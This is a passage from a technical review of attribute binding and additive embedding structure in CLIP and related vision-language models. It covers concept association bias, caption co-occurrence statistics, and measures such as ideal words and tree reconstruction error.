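That number is close to what a bag of words predicts. Three of the five labels, "red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube", name a color and a shape that are both in the image. A model that recognizes every feature but has no information about how they pair up would choose among these three at random and be right 33% of the time. The earlier calculation with perpendicular concept vectors had the same ambiguity, since "red cube" and "red sphere" were equally similar to the scene. CLIP's errors also fit a bag of words. Only the color was wrong in 53% of them, only the shape in 45%, and both in under 2%.

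The 31% score is for a group of eight color-shape combinations held out for testing. On a smaller group of two, brown cubes and green cylinders, CLIP scored only 7%. Random guessing among the three fitting labels would score higher than that, so CLIP must systematically prefer some wrong combinations.

Lewis and colleagues also tried replacing CLIP's text encoder with composition functions from distributional semantics. They kept CLIP's image embeddings fixed, learned a vector or matrix for each word, and combined these into label vectors. The eight test combinations never appeared as correct labels in training, although each color and each shape appeared in other correct labels. The "role-filler" method in the table uses circular convolution to bind each word to a vector for its grammatical role, then adds the results.

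| Text side | One object, new combinations | Two objects, training | Two objects, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92% | 27% | 31% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 79% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Addition | 85% | 32% | 21% |
| Role-filler | 81% | 25% | 20% |
| Multiplication | 5% | 87% | 0.1% |
| Circular convolution | 4% | 46% | 0.3% |
| Adjective matrices | 1% | 99% | 0.1% |

The table shows the same trade-off as the earlier work on product vectors. Addition carries over to new combinations of a single object, but it can't learn the two-object task even on the training images. Adjective matrices learn the training images almost perfectly but score near zero on new combinations, which is much worse than guessing. These models have presumably learned to score the combinations that were correct in training higher, so they rank the new ones lower.

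Matrices may still be able to bind in principle. The training set has only 14 combinations, so a flexible model can do well by memorizing them, without learning how "red" modifies shapes in general.

A third task tested spatial relations, such as "cylinder behind cube" against "cube behind cylinder". Here too, no model did better than chance on new combinations.

### Other contrastive models

The failure also occurs in models trained differently from OpenAI's CLIP. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested several models that score images and captions through a shared embedding space in *Is CLIP ideal?*, including SigLIP, CoCa and BLIP. CoCa adds a loss for writing captions, and BLIP trains on web captions that its makers filtered and supplemented with synthetic ones.

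| Model | Colored shapes (CLEVR-bind) | ARO attribution | Object positions (WhatsUp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 22% | 61% | 32% |
| SigLIP | 13% | 48% | 26% |
| CoCa | 19% | 51% | 25% |
| BLIP | 11% | 59% | 24% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 25% |

None of the alternatives beat the original CLIP on any of these tests. The models differ in both training data and loss, so we can't separate the effects of the two from this table. But we see no sign in it that these changes to the loss lead to binding. BLIP's 59% on ARO attribution is far below the 88% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported. They used a version fine-tuned on COCO captions, which may explain the gap.

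All of these scores come from the first few years of contrastive image-text models, so they are a poor guide to newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, or to embedding models built on multimodal language models.

### Why a matching score can't locate the fault

A failed match could come from either encoder or from a mismatch between the two. As an example of a mismatch, suppose two images that differ only by a swap have embeddings that differ by $v-v'=(0.2,\,0)$, and their captions' embeddings differ by $u-u'=(0,\,0.2)$. Both encoders represent the swap, but $(v-v')\cdot(u-u')=0$, so the model can't match both images to their captions correctly.

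Diwan and colleagues paraphrased the Winoground captions with synonyms, automatic rewording and translation into German and back, so that the two captions of an item no longer had exactly the same words. When they combined the paraphrases' scores with those of the originals, CLIP's group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%. The test doesn't identify the cause of CLIP's difficulty, but they concluded that shared wording is probably not the main obstacle and that the problem more likely lies in connecting the text with the image.

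The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. Paraphrases of "a human viewing a cat on a screen" and of the swapped caption both still mention a person, a cat, a screen and looking. If the text encoder kept only a bag of concepts, paraphrasing wouldn't help it tell the two captions apart either.

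## Wrong colors from familiar pairings: concept association bias

CLIP mostly guesses when matching colors to objects that have no typical color, such as cubes and spheres, but it can do much worse than guessing with objects that do, such as lemons. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed CLIP a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant and asked for the color of the lemon. CLIP chose purple, and it chose yellow for the eggplant. They call this error concept association bias, meaning that CLIP gives an object an attribute because the attribute fits something else in the image.

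### The lemon and the eggplant

The pictures came from the Natural-Color Dataset, which shows fruits and vegetables on a white background. Yamada and colleagues picked 13 kinds, such as bananas, carrots and plums, and placed two different kinds side by side to make 494 images. The prompt named one of the two: "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [color]." CLIP chose the color from red, yellow, purple, green and orange. For images with a single object, the prompt said "the object" instead of naming it.

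CLIP named the right color for 93% of the single objects. With two objects in the image, it was right 1% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice among five colors. In 93% of these two-object cases, it named the color of the other object. So CLIP still recognized the colors in the image but assigned them to the wrong object.

Placing the objects one above the other or making one larger made little difference to the result. CLIP chose the other object's color 84% to 94% of the time across nine versions of its image encoder. The bias also persisted with meaningless prompts such as "This prompt is random lemon purple", and even when "is not" replaced "is" in the prompt.

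*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a larger CLIP model from the open-source OpenCLIP project. The prompts mentioned the second object without naming it, as in "a red strawberry and another object". The model chose the right color 11% of the time and the other object's color 87% of the time. It made the same error with temperature (26% right, 74% the other object's), size (34% and 66%) and shape (38% and 62%).

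### Why purple beats yellow

Yamada and colleagues explain the error by treating the image and the prompt as two bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already covers the lemon and its yellow color, which leaves the eggplant unmatched. None of the five answers names an eggplant, but "purple" is the closest match.

A small calculation with additive embeddings shows how this can happen. Give lemon, eggplant, yellow and purple a vector of length one each. Let each object have similarity 0.4 with its typical color (an invented number), and let all other pairs be perpendicular. The image embedding is lemon plus eggplant. Its dot products with the two captions are equal:

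$$(u_{\text{lemon}}+u_{\text{eggplant}})\cdot(u_{\text{lemon}}+u_{\text{purple}})=1+0.4=1.4,$$
$$(u_{\text{lemon}}+u_{\text{eggplant}})\cdot(u_{\text{lemon}}+u_{\text{yellow}})=1+0.4=1.4.$$

Purple gets its 0.4 from the eggplant, and yellow gets its 0.4 from the lemon. But cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the vectors. Lemon and purple are perpendicular, so their sum has length √2. Lemon and yellow partly point the same way, so their sum is longer, √(2 + 2 × 0.4) = √2.8. The image vector has length √2, which gives

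$$s(\text{lemon, purple})=\frac{1.4}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=0.70,\qquad s(\text{lemon, yellow})=\frac{1.4}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{2.8}}=0.59.$$

Purple scores higher than yellow because "yellow" partly repeats what "lemon" already contributes. Adding the visible colors to the image vector raises the scores to 0.84 for purple and 0.71 for yellow.

Two further predictions follow from the same vectors. "Lemon, green" scores 0.50, so CLIP's wrong answers should be the other object's color rather than just any color, and they were. "Lemon, eggplant" scores 1.00, so CLIP should choose the other object's name over its color when both are available. Yamada and colleagues tested this by adding the object names to the list of answers, and CLIP mostly switched to names. A sum is enough to produce the error, but this doesn't prove that CLIP's embeddings are sums.

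Independent evidence also indicates that image encoders' vectors for objects carry the objects' typical colors. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) converted photographs of 708 kinds of object to grayscale and evened out the brightness. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a frozen network's internal vectors, to predict each object's typical color. On kinds of object not seen in training, the probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common color, which is right 14% of the time, for CLIP and four other image encoders. CLIP did not clearly beat the encoders trained without captions, so an image encoder can apparently learn from pictures alone that eggplants are purple.

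Color also biases how CLIP names objects. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a CLIP model's accuracy at naming fruits fell from 81% to 51% when the fruits had altered colors, and its prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted toward "lemon".

### A bias or a guess

To test whether familiar associations cause the error, Yamada and colleagues used an image generator to make images of fruits and vegetables in unnatural colors, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP still chose the right color for about 80% of single objects. With two objects, it chose the right color 44% of the time and the other object's color 52% of the time. Recoloring the original photographs gave similar results.

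If red and green have no special similarity to lemons or eggplants, "lemon, red" and "lemon, green" both score 0.71 against an image vector made of all four concepts. CLIP therefore can't distinguish them, much as with swapped captions.

Guessing between the two colors would be right about half the time, so a 1% score means CLIP consistently picks the wrong one. Always choosing the natural color that CLIP rejects would score well, but it would exploit the typical colors of lemons and eggplants and would not show whether CLIP can identify which object is yellow.

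In Fathi and colleagues' test with unnatural colors, the OpenCLIP model did somewhat better, choosing the right color 62% of the time and the other object's color 36%. This may reflect weak binding, but a model with no binding could also get some of these images right. Some of them swap the objects' typical colors, such as a purple carrot next to an orange eggplant. That image contains the same four concepts as one with an orange carrot and a purple eggplant. A strict bag-of-concepts model would answer "purple" for the carrot in both, which is wrong for the natural image and right for the swapped one.

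Kang and colleagues also tested two versions of CLIP on pairs from the Natural-Color Dataset. The test had two possible answers, and the models scored 71% and 63%, above the 50% expected by chance. That would make sense if the captions named both objects, because the bias depends on the caption leaving one out.

Yamada and colleagues also looked for the bias in ordinary photographs, using color questions from VQA-v2, a standard dataset of questions about images. They sampled 100 of CLIP's errors and judged by eye that roughly 50 fit the bias. In one, a banana appears with black-and-white portraits, and CLIP calls the banana black.

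This is weaker evidence than the fruit experiment. Most photographs contain several colors, so a model that guessed among them would also often name the color of some other object. CLIP also makes color errors that look similar but don't require an association between particular objects and colors. According to *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025), when a black, white or gray object stood on a colored background, CLIP named the object's color correctly in only 0.19% of cases and otherwise gave the background's.

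### Contrastive and other training objectives

Yamada and colleagues ran the natural-color test on models with other training objectives. BLIP and BLIP-2 each have three outputs. One compares separate embeddings as CLIP does, one processes image and text together and decides whether they match, and one writes captions word by word. OFA learns only by generating its output step by step. The bias score in the table is

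$$\frac{\text{(other object's color)}-\text{(right color)}+1}{2},$$

with both accuracies as fractions, so 0.5 means that the model chose the two equally often.

| Model and output | One object | Two objects: right color | Two objects: other object's color | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93% | 1% | 93% | 0.96 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 85% | 9% | 88% | 0.90 |
| BLIP, matching | 93% | 12% | 84% | 0.86 |
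| BLIP, captioning | 86% | 44% | 47% | 0.52 |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 84% | 14% | 84% | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 93% | 33% | 63% | 0.65 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 78% | 36% | 56% | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 98% | 60% | 38% | 0.39 |
| OFA | 88% | 86% | 8% | 0.11 |

The contrastive outputs have the strongest bias and OFA has the weakest. The comparison within BLIP is the most informative because its three outputs come from one model, whereas OFA differs from CLIP in much more than its loss.

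But a low bias score doesn't show that a model can bind. In natural-color images the right answer is always the typical color, so a model that generates text could answer "yellow" for a lemon without using the image. In a follow-up experiment, Yamada and colleagues put a small transformer on top of frozen CLIP encoders, so that image and text could interact, and trained it on VQA-v2. On natural colors, right answers rose from 1% to 35%, and answers naming the other object's color fell from 93% to 9%. On unnatural colors, right answers fell from 44% to 22%, and the model usually chose a color that wasn't in the image. It had apparently learned which colors objects usually have. OFA's 86% could come partly from the same knowledge.

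The bias also persists when captions are scored without cosine similarity. Fathi and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier, which picks the caption that best helps an image generator remove noise from the image. The classifier uses the same text encoder as their OpenCLIP model. On natural colors, it chose the right color 21% of the time and the other object's color 64% of the time, so the bias was weaker but still strong.

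### Predicting errors from caption statistics

Eggplants and purple go together in the world, and presumably in captions. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether such statistics predict CLIP's accuracy more generally. They counted words in the 400 million captions of the LAION-400M dataset and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words:

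$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

PMI is high when two words appear in the same caption more often than expected from their separate frequencies. It is useful here because CLIP also does worse on rare concepts, and PMI largely separates the rarity of a pair from the rarity of its individual words.

They then generated images for 200,000 pairs. Each image showed an ImageNet object, such as a broom, and a second concept. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet object. In another test, they pasted a small picture of the second concept into a real ImageNet photograph. They also tested LLaVA, a language model that receives its visual input from CLIP, on questions about images. The last column compares the 5% of cases with the highest PMI to the 5% with the lowest.

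| Test | Correlation of PMI with accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated images | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, edited photographs | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA, questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, open-ended questions (VQAv2) | 0.62 | 15 points |

CLIP is either right or wrong about a single image, so a correlation as high as 0.97 can only describe average accuracy at different levels of PMI. These averages rise very steadily with PMI, but the gap of 14 points is a better measure of how much the pairing matters. Larger models reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

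Familiar pairings help in these tests because the task is to say what is in the image, but they hurt in the lemon test, where the task is to say which object has a property. The additive calculation is consistent with both results. If an image embedding is the sum of the embeddings of a broom and a companion object, the caption "broom" scores 0.71 when the two objects are unrelated and 0.84 when their similarity is 0.4.

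Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, give a reason not to overstate the role of co-occurrence. They selected test images and captions whose objects had never all appeared together in the model's training data, though some pairs within a larger combination may have. CLIP found the image that fit a caption about as well for these as for familiar combinations, and the frequencies of the individual objects predicted its success. The result shows that CLIP can recognize objects in new combinations, but it doesn't show that CLIP can bind attributes to them, because a bag of concepts is often enough for this kind of search.

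### What the correlations leave open

Pairs with low PMI are also unusual in many other ways. For example, an image generator may draw them badly, or make the main object smaller or harder to recognize. Pasting objects into real photographs avoids most of these problems, and the correlation persists, though weaker. But the two tests may not measure the same thing. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on edited photographs, the gap on new edited photographs shrank from 10 points to 1, while the correlation on the generated images hardly changed.

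It is also unclear whether the captions are responsible. Words that often appear in the same caption tend to name things that often appear in the same scene, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that encoders can learn such associations without any text. Captions also leave out much of what is visible, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes CLIP's bias toward objects to the choice of concepts that captions mention. When Qu and Xie used OpenAI's original CLIP in LLaVA, the LAION statistics predicted LLaVA's accuracy almost equally well, even though that CLIP was not trained on LAION-400M. PMI therefore seems to capture regularities of the web as a whole, and can't be used to identify one dataset's captions as the cause.

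Theory gives a reason to suspect that the contrastive objective contributes to this bias. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) splits CLIP's embeddings into object, background and interaction terms, and derives that training pulls the image vector of a background toward the text vector of an object that often appears in front of it. The same pull between images of eggplants and the word "purple" would produce the similarity that the lemon calculation assumes. However, the derivation treats each term as a vector that can move freely, while in a real network all the terms depend on the same weights.

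Settling the matter requires changing the training data and measuring the effect. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this for language models by editing how often two names occur together in the training text and then retraining. Adding co-occurrences improved accuracy on the facts in question and had little effect on others, but accuracy stayed short of perfect, so other documents evidently contributed too. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models while controlling the variety of image styles and the object classes in the training data. A similar experiment for the color bias would train two CLIP models on the same pictures, removing "purple" from the eggplant captions for one of them, and then test both on the lemon's color.

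## Measuring additive structure in caption embeddings

The lemon calculation assumed that CLIP's embeddings are sums of concept vectors. Matching scores can't confirm this because they measure only how similar an image vector is to a caption vector, so researchers have to examine the vectors themselves. Captions are easier to start with than images because anyone can write one for every combination of color and shape, including combinations nobody has photographed.

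### From a grid of captions to ideal words

In an additive set, every composite's embedding is a common mean plus one vector per factor value. Trager and colleagues proved that a set is additive exactly when the difference between any two composites' embeddings depends only on the values they don't share. For example, the step from "a small cat eating" to "a big cat eating" must equal the step from "a small dog drinking" to "a big dog drinking". This condition is sufficient because any composite can be reached from any other by changing one factor at a time. If each change adds the same vector whatever the other values are, the final embedding is the starting one plus one vector per changed value.

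The bound on dimensions becomes stricter relative to the number of labels as the grid grows. UT Zappos, a dataset of shoe photographs, combines 12 types of shoe with 16 finer attributes. Additive embeddings of its 192 possible labels would span at most 27 dimensions.

The vectors for the individual values are not unique, because adding the same vector to every color and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. Trager and colleagues make them unique by requiring the color vectors to sum to zero, and likewise the shape vectors. They call the resulting vectors ideal words. An ideal word therefore depends on which other values are in the set. If red and blue are the only colors, their ideal words are opposites, and including green changes both.

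Real embeddings are never exactly additive, so in practice one looks for the closest additive set, meaning the one with the smallest total squared distance to the actual embeddings. Trager and colleagues showed that averaging finds it:

1. Choose the factors and their values, and write a caption for every combination with one template, such as "an image of a red cube".
2. Embed the captions and scale the embeddings to length one.
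3. Average all the embeddings to get the mean $u_0$.
4. For each value, average the embeddings of the captions that contain it and subtract $u_0$. This gives the ideal word.
5. For each composite, add the mean and its ideal words. This gives the additive approximation $\tilde u_z$.
6. Subtract the approximation from the actual embedding $u_z$. This gives the interaction term.

A natural summary is the share of the variation among the embeddings that the approximation accounts for:

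$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z\|u_z-\tilde u_z\|^2}{\sum_z\|u_z-u_0\|^2}.$$

### A nearly additive set that still binds

Take four objects with invented embeddings of three numbers each.

| Object | Embedding | Additive approximation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1, 0.1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Red sphere | (1, −1, −0.1) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −0.1) |
| Blue cube | (−1, 1, −0.1) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −0.1) |
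| Blue sphere | (−1, −1, 0.1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) |

The mean is zero, so the ideal word for red is the average of the two red objects' embeddings, (1, 0, 0), and the one for blue is (−1, 0, 0). The ideal words for cube and sphere are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Each interaction term has squared length 0.01 and each embedding has squared length 2.01, so R² is 1 − 0.01/2.01, or about 0.995.

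Now form the two possible scenes as sums of objects:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}=(0,\,0,\,0.2),\qquad u_{\text{blue cube}}+u_{\text{red sphere}}=(0,\,0,\,-0.2).$$

The color and shape terms cancel, so the scenes differ only in the third coordinate, which is part of the residual when computing R². This coordinate is positive when the cube is red and negative when the cube is blue. A linear classifier can therefore recover which color belongs to which shape perfectly, even though the object vectors are 99.5% additive.

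For two factors with two values each, Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, give a general formula for the interaction term:

$$i_{\text{red cube}}=\tfrac14\left(u_{\text{red cube}}-u_{\text{red sphere}}-u_{\text{blue cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}\right).$$

The bracket is the difference between the two scenes, so any deviation from additivity, however small, separates them. Whether a classifier can use this deviation in practice depends on how much the embeddings vary for other reasons, such as wording.

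In the example, the two scene vectors point in opposite directions only because the mean is zero. If every object also had a fourth coordinate of 1, representing whatever all captions have in common, R² would stay the same because the formula subtracts the mean. But the scenes would become (0, 0, 0.2, 2) and (0, 0, −0.2, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the classifier would still separate them perfectly.

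Interaction terms can also noticeably affect the scores even when R² is high. Trager and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear map to the text embeddings and undo it on the image side without changing any dot product. In the example, multiplying the third coordinate by 10 for every text and dividing it by 10 for every image keeps all the dot products the same but lowers R² for the text from 0.995 to 0.67. Only exact additivity survives every such change. Approximate additivity describes one encoder's geometry, and its effect on matching also depends on the other encoder.

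### How additive CLIP's captions are

Trager and colleagues measured how far CLIP's caption embeddings lie from their additive approximations, using the labels of two datasets, UT Zappos and MIT-States. MIT-States combines 245 objects with 115 adjectives. For comparison, they replaced the ideal-word sum with the average of two ordinary embeddings, one for the attribute and one for the object ("real words"). They also repeated the measurements with an untrained encoder that had the same architecture but random weights.

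| Encoder and labels | To ideal-word sum | To real-word average | Between two captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, MIT-States | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Trained, UT Zappos | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Untrained, MIT-States | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Untrained, UT Zappos | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Ideal words fit much better than real words. An untrained encoder places all captions close together, so every distance is small, including the errors. Trager and colleagues also take these small errors as a sign that embeddings are already compositional before training. But as a fraction of the distance between two captions, the error is 29% and 28% for the trained encoder and 40% and 71% for the untrained one, so by this standard training made the captions more additive.

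R² can be estimated from the table, because the average squared distance between two vectors of a set is twice their average squared distance from the mean. The table's entries are probably plain distances, although Trager and colleagues define them as average squared distances. If the entries were squared distances, the trained encoder would have an R² of only 0.41 on MIT-States and 0.45 on UT Zappos, and the untrained encoder would have −0.43 on UT Zappos. A negative value is impossible, because the best additive approximation can't be worse than the mean alone. If the entries are plain distances, R² is a little over 0.8 for the trained encoder on both datasets, and for the untrained one it is roughly 0.65 on MIT-States and close to zero on UT Zappos. Interaction terms would then account for 15 to 20% of the variation in trained caption embeddings, far more than in the three-coordinate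 example.

An untrained network's embeddings can be additive because the captions share words. "An image of a red cube" and "an image of a blue cube" differ in one word, and in a random transformer, changing that word has roughly the same effect on the embedding whatever the noun is. To separate this effect from meaning, Trager and colleagues used words whose relations don't show in their spelling, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or countries and their capitals. When they projected the embeddings into a few dimensions, only the trained encoder's embeddings formed approximate parallelograms. Training also brought phrases with the same meaning, such as "a photo of a" and "a picture of a", closer together than they were in the untrained encoder.

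In their 2024 paper, Trager and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict a third symbol from two others and tracked how additive its embeddings were during training. When two factors contributed independently to the prediction and each had its own input symbol, the embeddings were roughly additive from the start. When the researchers scrambled the inputs so that neither symbol corresponded to a factor, additivity was absent at first and emerged with training. With data without such independent factors, training destroyed the untrained network's additivity. So additivity in the trained transformer isn't just left over from its initial state, but template captions alone can't prove the same for CLIP.

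Additivity is also weaker for idioms, as one would expect. Trager and colleagues found larger errors for sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" than for similar sets of ordinary phrases.

### Using ideal words in place of captions

If interaction terms don't matter for a task, ideal words should work as well as full captions. Trager and colleagues tested this by having CLIP (ViT-L/14) name the attribute and object in photographs. In the "pairs" condition, CLIP compared each image with a caption for every combination (28,175 captions for MIT-States). With ideal words or real words, it compared the image with the 115 attributes and 245 objects separately, then combined the best-matching attribute and object into an answer.

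| Labels | MIT-States: both right | Attribute | Object | UT Zappos: both right | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

Ideal words beat real words in every column and beat the full captions in four of six. Discarding the interaction terms may help because most of the 28,175 combinations never occur in the test photographs, and the terms for strange combinations may mostly add noise. On UT Zappos, which has fewer labels, dropping the interaction terms lowered the full-label score by 1.6 points.

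These results show that a sum is enough to name a single object about as well as CLIP can. They don't test binding, because a photograph with one labeled object and one labeled attribute allows only one pairing.

Trager and colleagues also used ideal words to remove unwanted associations. CLIP tends to classify birds partly by their background, so it does badly on water birds photographed on land. To correct this, they wrote each label with several backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. On Waterbirds, a dataset built around this problem, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. On celebrity photographs with hair color as the label and gender as the unwanted factor, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, and the gap between it and average accuracy shrank from 14.9 to 1.6 points.

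This is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks. If the caption embeddings were perfectly additive, the difference between "landbird" and "waterbird" would be the same with every background, and a single shared background would work as well as the average. If averaging worked better, the gain would have to come from interaction terms that cancel out. The improvement over captions that mention no background doesn't show whether the embeddings are additive or contain interactions that averaging cancels.

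The retrieval experiment tests a sum more directly. The task was to find a photograph of a particular garment, given a description of the scene and five other photographs of the garment. Trager and colleagues started with the embedding of a caption such as "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch". They subtracted the average image embedding of shirts and added the average image embedding of this particular shirt. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right image always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

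| Query | Score |
|---|---|
| Caption alone | 17.6 |
| Caption plus the garment's images, without subtracting shirts in general | 22.1 |
| PALAVRA, a method that trains a new word for each garment | 28.4 |
| Caption, minus shirts in general, plus this shirt | 37.0 |

This procedure required no training. It works only if the step from a generic shirt to this one is similar across scenes, and if a step measured between images is also meaningful when added to a caption's embedding. Since it does work, image differences and text differences point in similar directions, at least for the identity of a garment. Matching swapped captions correctly requires the same alignment for the difference between the two assignments, which success with shirts doesn't guarantee.

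Ideal words can also steer an image generator. The prompt "a photo of a green house" can mean a green-colored house or a greenhouse. Trager and colleagues got green-colored houses when they built the prompt's representation from ideal words computed by averaging over five colors and four objects. When they computed "green" only from its combination with "house" and amplified it, the pictures became more like greenhouses. Adding a context such as "on a street" as a third factor also worked, but more complex contexts such as "in a volcano" gave poor results. This evidence is qualitative, and the generator uses the text encoder's vectors for every word piece rather than the single embedding that CLIP compares with images.

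### Comparing a phrase with the sum of its words

A simpler measure, which needs no grid, is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a phrase and the sum of the embeddings of its words. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, computed this for 5,000 pairs such as "bird" and "swamp", comparing "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". CLIP-type text encoders scored between 0.85 and 0.93, compared with 0.99 for word2vec and 0.79 for BERT, a language model trained on text alone. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that CLIP-type text encoders behave much like a bag of words.

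The trouble is that the two single-word captions are already very similar to each other. Suppose their cosine similarity is $c$, and suppose the phrase's embedding ignored one of the words completely and equaled the embedding of the other. Its cosine similarity with the sum would still be

$$\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average similarities that Zaazou and Thomas report.

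| Text encoder | Between the two words | Phrase with sum of words | If the phrase ignored one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

None of the CLIP-type encoders clearly beats a phrase vector that ignores half of the phrase. They may still have additive structure, because the large shared mean dominates the comparison. Even an exactly additive encoder would score below perfect, since adding two caption embeddings counts the mean twice. But the numbers don't support the comparison with word2vec.

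The comparison has other problems too. Word2vec has no phrase encoder, so its phrase vectors presumably came from adding or averaging word vectors, which would almost guarantee the 0.99 result. BERT received bare words, while the CLIP-type models received a shared template, which raises similarities. And "bird, swamp" is a list without grammar, so it can't test whether an encoder ignores grammar.

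*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) includes more useful comparisons for general text-embedding models. For models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the embeddings of "red" and "ball" was almost as similar to "red ball" as the paraphrase "red-colored ball" was, and more similar than "ball is red-colored" or either word alone. The near tie with a paraphrase is more impressive than the advantage over single words, which is partly automatic because the sum of two vectors that each resemble a third usually resembles it more than either does.

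### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more general measure. The researcher supplies the structure of each input, for example that a scene consists of (red, cube) and (blue, sphere), and chooses a rule for combining two vectors into one. An optimizer then looks for the vectors for red, cube and so on whose combinations come closest to the actual representations. The tree reconstruction error is the average remaining distance:

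$$\text{TRE}=\frac1n\sum_{x}\delta\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the actual representation, $\hat f(x)$ is the one built from parts, and $\delta$ is a distance of the researcher's choice. With addition as the rule and squared distance as $\delta$, the best vectors for a complete grid are those that Trager and colleagues' averaging finds.

What a low error means depends on the rule. If any rule is allowed, one always achieves zero error by mapping each pair of parts to whatever the encoder produced. Plain addition can't record which attribute belongs to which object, so Andreas used $A\theta+B\theta'$ for scenes with two objects, where the fitted matrices $A$ and $B$ treat the left and right parts differently. An encoder that binds attributes to objects can have a low error under this rule, but it can't have zero error under plain addition of concepts.

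On two-word phrases, the measure with addition and cosine distance agreed moderately with human judgments. People tended to judge phrases with higher error as less compositional (a correlation of −0.34). For example, "polo shirt" had a low error and "nest egg" had a high one.

A low error can also mean that the representations carry little information. In one of Andreas's experiments, the error started low because the untrained network barely distinguished its inputs. In another, 100 pairs of networks developed codes for describing objects to each other, and pairs whose codes had low error tended to communicate worse. Some speakers sent the same message every time, which fits any additive scheme perfectly.

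*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the error for the true attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. Another variant, in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), uses the encoder's own representations of the parts and fits only the rule that combines them. These representations are closer to Trager and colleagues' real words than to their ideal words, so a high error may mean only that a word has a different vector on its own than in a phrase.

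### Held-out combinations and shuffled labels

The approximations so far were fitted to the same embeddings they were tested on. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) predicted embeddings for combinations of concepts that they had left out of the fit. They took 2,458 sentences from a dialogue dataset with labels for concepts such as location and genre, and averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave 90 averages. To predict each average, they fitted concept vectors to the other 89 and added up the vectors for its concepts. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels.

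| Model | Cosine: real labels | Cosine: shuffled | Right one in nearest five: real labels | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama 2 has the highest cosine and the lowest retrieval rate. Its cosine is high even with shuffled labels, so most of that similarity reflects what all sentences have in common. An untrained BERT is the extreme case, with a cosine of 0.9884 for real labels and 0.9882 for shuffled ones.

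Guo and colleagues conclude that additive structure emerges in training. But the same untrained BERT had the right combination among its nearest five 44% of the time, as often as after a million training steps. Sentences about the same concepts share words, which helps retrieval even when all the cosines are nearly identical. Shuffling the labels controls for the common mean but not for shared words. Detecting the effect of shared words requires an untrained encoder or captions that don't share words.

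### Choosing a measure

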